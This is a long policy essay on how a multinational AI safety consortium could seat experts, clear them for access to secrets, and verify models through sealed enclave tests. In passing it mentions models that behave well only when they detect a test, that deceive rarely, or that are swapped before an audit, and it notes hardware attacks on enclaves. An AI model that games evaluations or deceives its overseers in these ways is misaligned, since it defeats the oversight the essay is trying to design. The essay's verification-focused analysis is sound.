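A closed list would also need careful wording. During the negotiations on the Additional Protocol, Brazil proposed requiring the IAEA to find a "significant" inconsistency before it could visit certain places. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the other states refused because a government could then have argued that an inconsistency wasn't significant. If a consortium let State B exclude anyone who posed "a serious security concern", B could apply the phrase to almost any expert with an international career. "Undisclosed payments from a foreign intelligence service" is narrower, and a reviewer could check whether an expert had received them.

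### Rules a consortium could adopt

A host state can control who serves mainly by rejecting the most expert people one after another, leaving their applications unanswered, or shutting everyone out. Seven rules might help limit these tactics, though some have better precedents than others.

A **deadline with approval by silence** is the easiest to defend, because many states already accept one for inspectors. It should cover every permission that Ana needs. If B has 30 days each for her designation, visa and clearance, it can take 90 days without missing a deadline if the periods run one after another, but only 30 if they run at the same time. B's silence wouldn't give her a visa, though, so the members would have to change their laws to accept her letter of appointment as one. Even the 48-hour visa rule in the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* depends on an official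 who is willing to issue the visa.

A government is unlikely to give someone access to its most secret files just because it failed to answer an application in time. For clearances, a missed deadline could instead count as a refusal, so that Ana could at least appeal.

A **cap on objections** has a precedent in trade law, but apparently none for international inspectors. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 set up five-member panels to review certain import duties, and its successor kept them. The two governments in a dispute appoint most of the panel, and each may strike up to four of the other's candidates without giving a reason. If a struck candidate has not been replaced by the deadline, the seat goes to someone drawn by lot from the nominating government's own list.

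A cap on rejections also limits how long a state can keep a seat empty. Suppose B may reject two people and has 30 days to consider each nominee. If it waits until the last day each time, the third nominee is seated after 90 days, plus whatever time the consortium takes to propose new names. With the Additional Protocol's 98 days, the same tactic would delay the appointment by almost ten months. The consortium could save time by sending all three names at once, although proposing people one at a time gives the strictest nominee a slightly better chance of being seated.

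The right cap on strikes depends on how many people have the rarest skill the board needs. If two host states have two strikes each, the consortium needs five specialists in deceptive models to be sure that one of them can enter both countries. If only three are available, it can allow each host only one strike.

Once a host had used up its free strikes, it would have to give a **written reason from a closed list** for each further objection. The INF Treaty is a precedent for such a list, but without a reviewer to check the reasons, B could choose whichever was hardest to disprove.

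An **independent appeal on secret evidence** would supply the reviewer. There are at least two partial precedents:

- People on the UN's sanctions list for Islamic State and al-Qaida can apply to an Ombudsperson, who collects information from governments, including secrets that some of them agree to share. Since 2011, if she recommends taking someone off the list, this happens after 60 days unless the whole sanctions committee disagrees or a member refers the case to the Security Council. The committee that kept Iran's nuclear chief out of Vienna, by contrast, needed every member's agreement to let him travel.
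- Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission hears secret evidence against people whom the government wants to deport on security grounds. A cleared lawyer represents the person's interests, but generally can't speak to them after seeing the secrets. The commission can overrule the government.

Neither body decides who may see secrets, so applying their methods to model weights is an inference. The appeal would also have to work if B refused to take part. Under a useful rule in the standard safeguards agreement, quoted by the IAEA, if one side hasn't named its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The agreement also lets the Board demand urgent action from a state during a dispute. A consortium could similarly let its reviewer order that Ana keep her access to ordinary board papers during the appeal.

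Having the **experts choose the replacement** would stop B from rejecting people until it got someone it liked. The World Bank's centre for investment arbitration has a similar rule. If an arbitrator whom one side appointed resigns without his colleagues' consent, the centre's chairman picks the replacement. The side that appointed him loses its choice, so it gains less by pressing him to leave.

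A consortium's experts could rank several substitutes with each skill at the start of a term, which would give them less opportunity to favour a friend during a dispute. They might still choose people who think as they do, so the consortium's members might want to set the qualifications and let the experts judge only who meets them.

A rule could let experts **keep their vote when a state refuses them access** to evidence. This has a weak precedent in the 9/11 Commission, where most of the commissioners kept their seats without seeing the president's intelligence briefs. In the earlier example, three of five experts wanted to block a training run, and the host removed one of them, Ana. If she had kept her vote, the run would have stayed blocked. But she would have been voting without the evidence, and her colleagues might reasonably have given her opinion less weight.

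The last rule is that **no safety approval is valid while a member is shut out**. No treaty seems to contain this rule, and nuclear inspections have traditionally let work continue by default. Under the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), the agency couldn't ask a state to stop building or running a plant unless the Board explicitly decided that it should. The closest published proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would let a technical body refuse to permit a training run if its own staff lacked access. Applying this to each individual expert goes further, and the best argument for doing so is the Syrian case, in which the state had nothing to lose by waiting.

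| Rule | Precedent | Best experts rejected one by one | Delay without refusal | Everyone shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline with approval by silence | Yes, for inspectors | No help | Strong, if it covers visas | No help |
| Cap on objections | Only in other fields | Limits the damage | No help, and may encourage it | Makes it a breach of the treaty |
| Reasons from a closed list | Yes, for removing inspectors | Weak without a reviewer | No help | Makes it harder to justify |
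| Appeal on secret evidence | Partial | Strong, if the host obeys | Helps if silence counts as refusal | Weak, because the host may ignore the ruling |
| Replacement chosen by the experts | Partial | Saves the skill but not the person | Helps if substitutes already have access | No help |
| Vote that survives | Weak | Protects sitting members' votes | Protects sitting members' votes | Lets the board vote no |
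| No approval while a member is shut out | None | Protects members but not nominees | Strong | Strong |

A deadline, a cap on objections and a halt on approvals would together cover all three tactics. None is enough alone, because a state that has run out of objections has a reason to start delaying, and a halt on approvals doesn't help a nominee whom the host rejects before she joins the board. The appeal is the most useful addition, because without it a state that has used up its objections can't exclude even an obvious spy.

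### The suspected spy

A government could object that it will never join a consortium that might require it to let in a suspected spy. This objection is serious, since the United States said in 1981 that the right to reject inspectors had helped persuade states to accept safeguards.

But none of these rules would force B to let Ana into the building. B could use one of its free strikes to exclude her immediately and without explanation. If it had none left, it could show its evidence to the reviewer and keep her away from the weights until the ruling. If the reviewer ruled against her, she would also lose her seat, and one of the experts' substitutes would take it.

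The hard case is a state that has used all its strikes and has good evidence against another expert, but can't show it to any outsider without endangering the source. The state could still turn the expert away, but then no run at its data centre could get safety approval. Some governments would find even that condition unacceptable. They could ask for a higher cap on strikes, which would weaken the board, but less than an unlimited right to refuse would. In the roster example, a third strike would lower the chance that a panel of five includes one of the five strictest experts from about 80% to 68%.

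It is uncertain how many states would agree to this. More than 140 have brought an Additional Protocol into force, but that shows only that they accept deadlines for objecting, since they can still reject as many inspectors as they like.

The INF Treaty is more encouraging. Both sides must have expected some of the other's inspectors to gather intelligence, yet they agreed to limit the grounds for removing them. They relied heavily on escorts and on rules about what inspectors could look at. However, someone with unsupervised access to model weights might be able to copy them, whereas an inspector could not take a missile. A host might therefore accept strict limits on its right to keep people out of meetings but still want more discretion over who can use the weights.

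### One dispute and the whole project

If no run can be approved while a board member is shut out, a single dispute over a visa or a missing file might stop a project worth billions. An expert who opposed a run could also provoke such a dispute deliberately.

The consortium could limit this by making the halt depend on a ruling instead of a complaint. For example, Ana's complaint could suspend approval for at most ten days while the reviewer decides whether B has really shut her out. If he finds that she has what she needs, the vote would go ahead. If he finds that B excluded her for a good reason, a substitute who already has a visa and a clearance would get two weeks to read the file. The longest delay would then be 24 days, unless B refused to obey a ruling against it. These numbers are illustrative, but a delay of a few weeks is probably tolerable for a training run that takes months.

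The halt should also be limited to decisions to go further, such as starting a run or releasing a model. The board should be able to pause a run or shut down a dangerous model no matter which members are missing.

A host country might exclude an expert to stop a run. The rule would give it little new power, since it could already switch off its own data centre. If the consortium had data centres in several countries, the halt could be limited to those in the country that excluded the expert.

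The rule would be much more dangerous if a home state could use it. State A doesn't control the data centre in B, but it could stop the work there by taking away Ana's passport. So when a home state removes its own national, the board should continue with a substitute or, if there isn't one, with the remaining members.

In 1999, two arbitrators continued a case between a power company and Indonesia without the third, whom Indonesia had appointed. He had flown to the Netherlands for a hearing, but Indonesian officials intercepted him at Amsterdam airport and he returned to Jakarta. The other two ruled against Indonesia.

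If a safety approval always needs three votes from five seats, A could still stop a run by removing a supporter who would have cast the deciding vote. But a substitute from another country might also vote for the run.

If a rival outside the consortium were close to building AGI, even 24 days could seem too long to the members. They could allow an emergency override by four-fifths of the member states, with no vote for the state that shut the expert out. The override would be risky, because the members would probably use it when they were most afraid of losing a race and least willing to wait for bad news about their own model.

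## Who could issue clearances for a multinational board

A cap on objections won't help Ana much if State B alone decides whether she can be trusted with secrets. B could accept her as a board member and issue her visa on time, but its security service could still refuse her a clearance.

An expert who can examine the weights might be able to copy them, so somebody has to vet her. Her home state could do it instead of B, or the members could agree on common rules by treaty. The seat itself could entitle her to see the files, or a body outside the agencies she inspects could decide. Governments already use versions of all four arrangements, though mostly for people they chose themselves.

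### Taking the home state's word

Under NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020), which binds member states, each country investigates its own nationals and decides whether to grant, refuse or revoke a clearance. It then sends NATO a short certificate that gives the clearance's level and expiry date but not the evidence behind it.

The directive sets minimum standards. It lists 14 kinds of concern, from espionage to serious debt, and for the highest level of clearance investigators must normally look at the past ten years of a person's life. If the person has lived abroad, investigators may ask other countries to check their records. But only the home state weighs the results. If it revokes the person's clearance, the NATO body that employs them must cut off their access, and the directive gives them no appeal to NATO.

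NATO bodies have some protection against delay. If a clearance expires while the home state is still working on the renewal, the body can let the person keep her access, as long as it accepts the risk and reviews the decision every six months. In an emergency it can admit someone without the required clearance if there are no reasonable doubts about her loyalty, though a home state that wanted to keep her out could easily raise such doubts.

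Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013), the home state investigates, and the Council's secretariat decides whether its own officials may see classified information. If the home state reports a problem, the official can ask the secretariat for a hearing, and the secretariat can ask the home state to explain. If the home state's finding stands, the secretariat must refuse access. The official can appeal the refusal under EU staff rules, but this is probably of limited use because the secretariat had no choice.

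If the secretariat learns of a risk, it can also suspend someone whose home state has cleared them, but it can't admit anyone whose home state has rejected them.

If a consortium copied either system, B would lose its say over Ana's clearance and A would gain a complete veto. This would help Ana if she had displeased only B. B could still get around the system by classifying the weights as a national secret and never releasing them to the consortium.

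Countries outside the group need separate arrangements. The EU Council generally shares classified information with them only after making a security agreement. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes a European lab that would stay open to like-minded countries outside the EU. If the lab used the Council's rules, it would need such agreements before showing those countries' experts highly classified information.

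### Klaus Fuchs

B's best argument against accepting A's word is the case of Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he joined British research on the atomic bomb and began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. MI5, the British security service, had reports that he was a communist, including one from the German consul in Bristol. MI5 gave the reports little weight, partly because Nazi officials had an obvious motive for denouncing a refugee and partly because the bomb project badly needed physicists.

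In December 1943 Fuchs went to the United States with a British team to work on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Its head, General Leslie Groves, accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its scientists and did not investigate them himself. Early in 1944 MI5 advised British officials against telling the Americans about Fuchs's politics. That August he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and he later gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. He confessed in January 1950, after decrypted Soviet telegrams exposed him.

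The Fuchs case is so damaging to mutual trust because Britain was a close ally that wanted to keep the same secret and had no wish to harm the United States. Its desire to have Fuchs on the team was enough to make its assurance about him unreliable.

An American check in 1943 would probably not have caught Fuchs. He had never lived in the United States, although his sister did. The German police had a file on him, but the Americans could hardly have obtained it during the war. They would have had to ask MI5 about his ten years in Britain.

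If Groves had seen the reports of Fuchs's communism in MI5's file, he might have kept him out of Los Alamos. This is uncertain, because Groves knew about Robert Oppenheimer's communist associations and had him cleared anyway. American vetting also missed Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two Americans who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. When MI5 looked at Fuchs again after the war and intercepted his mail, it still found nothing.

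A second clearance check adds little unless it uses different evidence. If two independent checks would each catch half of all spies, together they would catch 75%. But if the second team mostly rereads the first team's file, the total stays close to 50%.

Extra checks also exclude honest people. If ten member states each vetted candidates like Ana, and each wrongly refused 5% of the honest ones, about 40% of honest candidates would fail at least one check. The real figure would be lower because the states would often make the same mistakes, but the extra checks would then also catch fewer spies. Fuchs's case is therefore a better argument for making A share its file than for giving every state its own veto.

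### Shared rules at Urenco

The closest precedent for several states sharing a secret technology is probably Urenco, a company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. The technology is sensitive because it can also make material for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop it together when they signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970.

The treaty, printed in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), gives questions about secrecy to a Joint Committee, which has one representative from each state and must decide unanimously. Each state protects the shared secrets with its own security measures, which must meet the minimum standards the three states have agreed. When they later allowed centrifuge secrets into the United States, they required an American agency to protect them at least as well,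 under an agreement published by the UK government (1990).

The treaty treats secrets that a state brings differently from secrets that the partners create together. If Germany hands over a document, the others can't lower its classification without German consent. Anything the three develop together falls under a common classification policy. A consortium could likewise make jointly trained weights a joint secret from the start, so that B could not claim them as its own merely because the computers are on its territory.

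But the Treaty of Almelo did not create joint clearances. A person can visit a restricted area only if her own state has cleared her and sent a written accreditation to the state she is visiting. Ana's own state, A, could therefore stop her by not sending the accreditation. B, the state she is visiting, might be able to stop her too, because the treaty doesn't expressly oblige a state to admit everyone who has been accredited.

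If A and B disagreed about whether Ana is a security risk, the treaty would offer little help. B could block any decision of the Joint Committee by voting against it. Arbitrators can hear disputes that the states fail to settle, but any other party can prevent this by objecting "on security grounds", which would be an obvious objection to raise in a dispute about Ana.

On the day the three states signed the treaty, they also signed an *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (Tractatenblad, 1970). It took effect immediately so that they could exchange secrets before the main treaty came into force. A consortium could likewise have its rules on clearing experts in force before anyone builds the data centre.

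Common standards did not prevent the worst leak from Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. Two years later he was given secret German centrifuge designs to translate, although his clearance reportedly didn't cover them. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, used what he had learned to build its enrichment programme, and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and others. Germany lost its designs through Dutch mistakes, so B would have a legitimate reason to ask how carefully A vets people and how every member controls what those people see once they are cleared.

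### Access that comes with the office

Some officeholders may see secrets without a clearance. Members of the US Congress and federal judges don't need one. Norway's Security Act exempts members of parliament, government ministers and Supreme Court judges from its clearance rules. NATO lets each country determine by law whether such people need a clearance to see NATO secrets, so its members already accept that some people see these secrets without a security service's approval.

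If a consortium's treaty gave Ana access because she held a seat, neither A nor B could stop her by refusing a clearance. But they might still argue about which files she needs. The US executive branch, for example, decides much of what it shows Congress, and the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders.

A member who is given access may also have to work without staff. After a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in July 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. Ana would understand the technology, but she could hardly check a frontier model without assistants, and access granted to her through her office would not automatically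 extend to them.

Governments have reasons to trust these officials, since voters choose members of Congress and the FBI investigates people nominated as federal judges by the president. Neither safeguard would apply to Ana. If her seat came with automatic access, B would probably demand a veto over the appointment instead. That would be better in one respect, because the other members would see B use the veto.

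Norway used to treat the board that heads its national audit office as cleared because of its position. In 2020 the Presidium, made up of parliament's presiding officers, proposed ending this (Storting, 2020). It argued that auditors may see more detailed secrets than parliament does, and that government agencies would find it easier to trust people who had met the usual clearance requirement.

### How Norway clears its intelligence overseers

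Norway's EOS Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence and security services, is an example of the fourth arrangement. Parliament elects its seven members for up to four years. They can't be sitting members of parliament or have worked for the services, and they need the highest Norwegian and NATO clearances.

The National Security Authority used to clear the members of the EOS Committee, which oversees it. In January 2009 the committee objected that an agency should not decide who could inspect it, and parliament changed the law. Ten years later the committee argued that parliament's administration should also clear the committee's staff, so that the government could not influence whom the committee hired. Under the current law, printed in the committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), parliament's administration clears members and staff, and the Presidium hears appeals.

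The law also addresses the problem the American nuclear safety board had, where members could have clearances and still be refused files. A committee member's authorisation covers everything the committee has a right to inspect, and the services must comply with the committee's decisions about what to examine. If the head of a service disagrees, he can only protest, and the committee must include the protest in its annual report. However, the committee can't demand ministries' internal documents, and the government decides what stays secret, so members may not be free to publish what they find.

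The committee's independence also depended on an agency that it oversaw. The Storting made the decision, but the National Security Authority supplied the evidence. In 2020 the Authority still carried out all the background checks, as the Storting acknowledged.

A consortium would find this hard to copy because it has no parliament. Its nearest equivalent would be the assembly of member states, which includes B, whose data centre Ana is supposed to inspect. Norway's audit office raised a similar objection in 2019, saying that parliament's administration should not clear the office's staff because the office audits that administration. The Presidium agreed that the office could keep clearing its own staff.

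### A clearance office for the consortium

The consortium could set up a clearance office with its own investigators. No international office seems to have had the final say over who may see several states' most sensitive secrets, which is a reason to doubt that governments would accept one. However, parts of the design already exist.

The members could probably agree on criteria easily, since NATO's list and the EU's are very similar. But both lists allow investigators to hold a person's speech against her if it suggests disloyalty. That test is risky for someone whose job may be to tell a government that its favourite project is dangerous. The letter of charges against Oppenheimer used his advice on the hydrogen bomb this way. The office should ask whether Ana would protect secrets, and the treaty should forbid the office to count her safety judgements against her.

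Common criteria do not guarantee consistent decisions. Norway applies a single test, whether there are reasonable grounds to doubt that a person is suitable, according to the EOS Committee's *Special report to the Storting on differing practices in security clearance cases* (2019). Yet the committee found that some people with ties to a foreign country were refused clearance, while others with comparable ties to the same country were cleared. Investigators from many countries would probably differ even more, so the office would need to compare each new case with its earlier decisions.

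A panel of five officials from different member states could decide clearances by majority vote. Officials from A and B could give evidence but not vote, so either state would have to persuade three panel members from other countries to keep Ana out. If the panel refused her, she could take her case to the consortium's independent reviewer.

The office might be slow. According to the EOS Committee's latest report, long processing times and poor coordination in Norway's clearance system have put careers on hold. A consortium could reduce the harm by clearing a pool of candidates before it has seats to fill.

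The more serious weakness is that the office would have few records of its own. It could interview Ana's colleagues, check her finances and read her papers, but it could not search A's police or intelligence files. If A wanted her off the board, it could claim to have damaging information that was too secret to share. If A had recruited her as a spy, it could say it knew of nothing against her. B could be just as selective if she had once worked there.

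The office could make this harder by asking for facts instead of verdicts. Every member state where Ana has lived would answer the same written questions, such as whether anyone has reported her for working with a foreign intelligence service, and a named official would sign the answers. The panel would give little weight to an accusation without evidence. In 1943, a direct question about whether anyone had reported Fuchs as a communist would have forced Britain to disclose what it knew or lie to an ally, and governments are probably more reluctant to lie in writing than to leave something out.

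Clearance checks would not stop a state determined to place a spy, because the state could keep incriminating information out of her file. The consortium would still have to limit what any one expert could copy.

### Ana's clearance under each arrangement

Suppose only one state wants to keep Ana out. It might be A, because she has criticised its AI programme, or B, because she has criticised the models in its data centre.

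| Arrangement | If only her home state A objects | If only the host state B objects |
|---|---|---|
| Home state clears her | A can stop her | B can't stop her through the clearance |
| Treaty like Almelo | A can stop her | B may be able to stop her, because the treaty doesn't expressly oblige it to admit her |
| Her seat gives her access | A can't stop her through a clearance | B can't stop her through a clearance, but may dispute which files she needs |
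| Consortium clearance office | A must persuade the panel, but controls some of the evidence | B must persuade the panel, but may control some of the evidence |

Governments would probably prefer the first arrangement, because many already use it. The consortium could then weaken A's veto by letting another member clear Ana. NATO and EU rules allow a country to investigate some foreigners if its own law permits. If Ana had worked in State C for eight years, C might know as much about her recent life as A does, and the consortium could accept a clearance from either.

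Candidates might then look for the most lenient state. To prevent this, C would have to ask A for its objections before deciding, and if the two states still disagreed, the case would go to the consortium's clearance office. An office that handled only disputed cases would be smaller and quicker than one that vetted everyone, and governments might find it easier to accept.

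## Oversight that requires less access to secrets

Ana would need a clearance less often if she could check a claim about a model without seeing the secrets behind it. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades, because states ask them to verify things they aren't allowed to examine closely. Engineers have recently begun to build systems for checking AI models in a similar way.

### Managed access

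The Additional Protocol lets a state ask for **managed access**, which means it may hide sensitive things from inspectors during a visit. The state can do this to protect trade secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon, or for safety reasons. IAEA guidance gives the example of a route through a building that avoids hazardous areas but still shows inspectors what the building is for. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists other measures, such as covering equipment, logging off computers and testing samples only for the presence or absence of certain chemicals.

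In return, the state can't use managed access to prevent the agency from establishing that a place contains no undeclared nuclear material. At some kinds of location, a state that can't let inspectors in at all must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them by other means. If State B covered half the racks in its data centre, a similar rule would require it to offer Ana another way to find out what those computers were doing, such as checking their power records.

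Under the older safeguards agreements, a state can keep its most sensitive design papers at the plant, under IAEA seal, and inspectors go there to read them.

Managed access gives a state less reason to fear any particular inspector, because she sees less. But the state still has to admit an inspector, and it can still refuse Ana. The state and the inspectors may also disagree about how much access is enough, and nobody impartial is at the site to decide.

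### The information barrier

In the 1990s the United States and Russia wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium they had removed from their weapons programmes. The agency normally measures plutonium in detail, but such measurements of a weapon part could reveal how to build one. From 1996 to 2002 the two countries and the agency worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative.

*The Trilateral Initiative*, by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recounts that the experts first looked for a measurement method that could not pick up any secrets. They found none, so they decided to let the instruments measure everything and to restrict their output. An **information barrier** is a device that compares secret measurements with limits that are not secret and shows only whether the object passes.

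As Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains, the device had to answer three questions:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is it weapons-grade? The experts took this to mean at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
3. Is there more of it than a minimum agreed for that site?

The prototype was a large box that measured the gamma rays and neutrons coming from the container. It flashed a green light for yes and a red light for no, and it disabled itself if anyone opened it.

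The parties considered having the agency confirm that the objects were real warheads or warhead parts, but they chose a more modest goal because confirming this would have put more secrets at risk. A container could therefore get three green lights even if its plutonium had never been in a bomb. That was probably acceptable, since the plutonium would be monitored either way.

By November 2001 the two countries had almost agreed on a model legal text. But the new Bush administration didn't support a list of disarmament steps that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. A separate American-Russian deal on plutonium had also drawn attention away from the initiative. In 2002 the governments declared the work a success and left it to later agreements to put the system into use, but none followed.

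The project's final report found no technical problem that would have stopped the agency from doing the job. According to Mayhew, however, the parties had not settled who would pay, when material could leave monitoring, or how everyone could be sure that the box gave true results.

The last of these matters most for AI. If the IAEA supplied the box, the United States or Russia would examine it by secret methods and might then keep it without saying why. If a state supplied the box, the agency couldn't be sure that the green light depended on what was being measured. The three parties concluded that they had to design, build and test the equipment together. American and Russian scientists kept working on the prototype and demonstrated it in 2009, but the IAEA would still have had to confirm for itself that the box worked.

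### A sealed test of an AI model

The closest equivalent for AI is a **secure enclave**, a part of a computer designed to hide its contents even from the computer's owner. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. It also uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a fingerprint of the enclave's software, a short code that changes if the software does. People elsewhere can check this fingerprint before they send the enclave any data.

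Suppose Ana has written prompts to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. She doesn't want the developer to see them, because it could train the model to pass. The developer doesn't want her to see the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, propose a procedure that would work like this:

1. Ana and the developer agree to run a test.
2. One of them starts an enclave, perhaps on a cloud company's computers, and pays for it.
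3. Each asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compares it with the expected one, which anyone should be able to work out from the software's published source code.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they first exchange dummy versions of the model and the test.
5. Ana uploads her prompts and the code that marks the answers. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. They also choose who will receive the result.
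6. Each reviews the other's code. They can black out parts that contain trade secrets, but the enclave certifies that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

Ana could do all of this from State A, without a visa or a clearance to see the weights. She might not need an export licence either, since she would never receive the weights. But the American order of June 2026 stopped foreigners from even using two models, and a similar order could cover sealed tests.

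Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with unpublished prompts on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. The prompts came from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts.

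Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had used the technology to protect both a leading developer's weights and another organisation's secret test. They don't report the model's scores. They put the extra computing at under 5%, citing the chipmaker Nvidia. They say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

The pilot didn't fully meet its own standard. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source functions would have been too much work, so some of Google's code remained uninspected. Google's services also signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which seems reasonable for a voluntary trial with a cooperative company, but two states that distrust each other would probably want stronger assurances.

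### What both sides still have to trust

The seal depends on the hardware. In 2025 researchers published two attacks that extract an enclave's secrets through a small device fitted between the computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the attacker needs physical access to the machine, so a well-guarded data centre is fairly safe. But if the enclave is in State B, B's own engineers could fit the device and read Ana's prompts.

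*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests small computing clusters that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and secure the computers, while the inspected side would watch everything that leaves the building. Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on security features built into AI chips, since researchers working alone on small budgets have broken similar features from leading companies, and manufacturers often can't fix such flaws in chips they have already sold.

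Some checks may not need a jointly trusted chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that records fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The owner gets a copy of everything the inspector receives, so it can confirm that the inspector gets only fingerprints. The inspector can later pick some fingerprints and have a secure facility check the data behind them. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Nobody seems to have built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

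Enclaves also have to be large enough for the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reported that Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the version on the newer Blackwell chips protects several linked together. Trask and colleagues have not yet tried clusters of many machines, which the largest models need.

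Ana must also know which model she has tested, because a developer could upload a well-behaved model for the audit and use a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that ties each result to fingerprints of the model and the test and publishes them. In the paper's design, the deployed model would also run in an enclave, so users could check that it was the one the auditors had tested.

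They tried the audit on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which they had to compress to fit. In the enclave, the compressed model produced about 1.8 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Most of the difference came from running the enclave on ordinary processors, and they expect a version on suitable AI chips to be far faster. The compressed model scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the original. A consortium should therefore be careful about approving a full model based on a test of its compressed copy.

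The choice of test may be the most political problem. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that many proposals for outside testing protect the developer's secrets but let the developer see or approve the test. In 2024 Britain's AI safety institute and Anthropic rehearsed a sealed test with GPT-2, an old public model, and a few public biology questions. Anthropic could read the institute's code but not its questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that in every use of these technologies up to then, the system's owner could refuse any research question.

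A state with the right to reject tests wouldn't need to keep Ana off the board. It could let her join and then reject her tests, and she would learn no more than if it had refused her a clearance. To prevent this, the consortium could let the developer object only to code that might leak secrets, and have its independent reviewer settle disputes.

Finally, both sides have to agree on what information a test can release. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could be as little as "pass" or "fail". Each answer would reveal at most one bit, so 1,000 answers could reveal at most 1,000 bits. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains eight trillion bits, so Ana could hardly steal it this way. But 1,000 bits would be more than enough to leak a typical encryption key, so the developer would still want to check what her code can access.

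A pass also doesn't show how close a model came to failing. If the limit is ten dangerous answers, a model that gives nine passes, and so does a model that gives none. The board could ask for the score as well, which would reveal very little of what the developer wants to keep secret.

### Problems nobody thought to test for

A sealed test covers only questions that somebody wrote in advance. It can also miss rare behaviour. If a model deceives people on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 500 random prompts has a 39% chance of catching it. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them might never be caught.

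A good investigator uses one odd result to decide what to try next. Each intermediate result tells her more about the model, which puts more of the developer's secrets at risk. Baker and colleagues discuss limiting how much she sees at each step, or physically isolating human auditors who volunteer for this. They also consider AI auditors, whose memory both sides could wipe afterwards. In 2025 they were unsure when AI agents would be good enough to do this work. Agents have improved a great deal since, and it may now be harder to agree on whose agent to use.

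Some investigations also require retraining the model or examining its internal workings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that human inspectors in a data centre both sides trust may be better for this than an enclave, because it is complicated to specify in advance what an enclave should allow. It also warns that it may be impossible to prove that testers have seen the most a very advanced AI model can do.

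A sealed test also cannot replace the computing records, site visits and staff interviews that might reveal a second model or a hidden bad result. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues caution that their value depends on how well the people involved can lie and how loyal they are to one another. They suggest that an inspecting country could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers.

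*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, but it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Scher and colleagues hope to rely eventually on monitoring built into chips, but even their draft treaty would begin by giving inspectors constant physical access to the chips.

| What the board wants to know | Can a sealed test answer it? | What else the board needs |
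|---|---|---|
| Does the model pass a test we have written? | Yes | Agreement on the test and what it releases |
| Is this the model people are using? | Yes, if the working copies also run in enclaves | Otherwise, inspectors at the site |
| Why does it behave this way? | Partly | Someone who can examine its internal workings |
| Is there another model? | No | Computing records and inspections |
| Did anyone hide a bad result? | No | Interviews and whistleblowers |

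A consortium could use this division to reduce the number of people who need a high clearance. On a board of five, perhaps two members and a few inspectors would have full access, and the other three members would write tests and vote on the results. Those three would still depend on their colleagues for some things, as most of the 9/11 commissioners did, but they could check some of what their colleagues told them. If State B refused to clear Ana, she could still do useful work.

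### Who can switch the test off

Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, whoever starts the enclave has only one special power, to turn it off, but that is enough to stop a test. If B ran the enclave, it could turn it off and blame a power cut or software fault, which Ana might find harder to challenge than a refused visa. B could also reject her code for one technical reason after another.

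A government might also have some control over enclaves outside its territory. The certificates that prove an enclave is genuine come from American chipmakers such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia. If the US government ordered them to stop certifying chips in a particular data centre, sealed tests there could no longer be trusted. This doesn't seem to have happened, but the June 2026 order shows how quickly the US government can cut off access to AI technology.

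The consortium could run the enclaves itself, in a building that several members guard. It could also rule that no training run may go ahead until the agreed tests have finished, so that B couldn't get a run approved by switching off an enclave.

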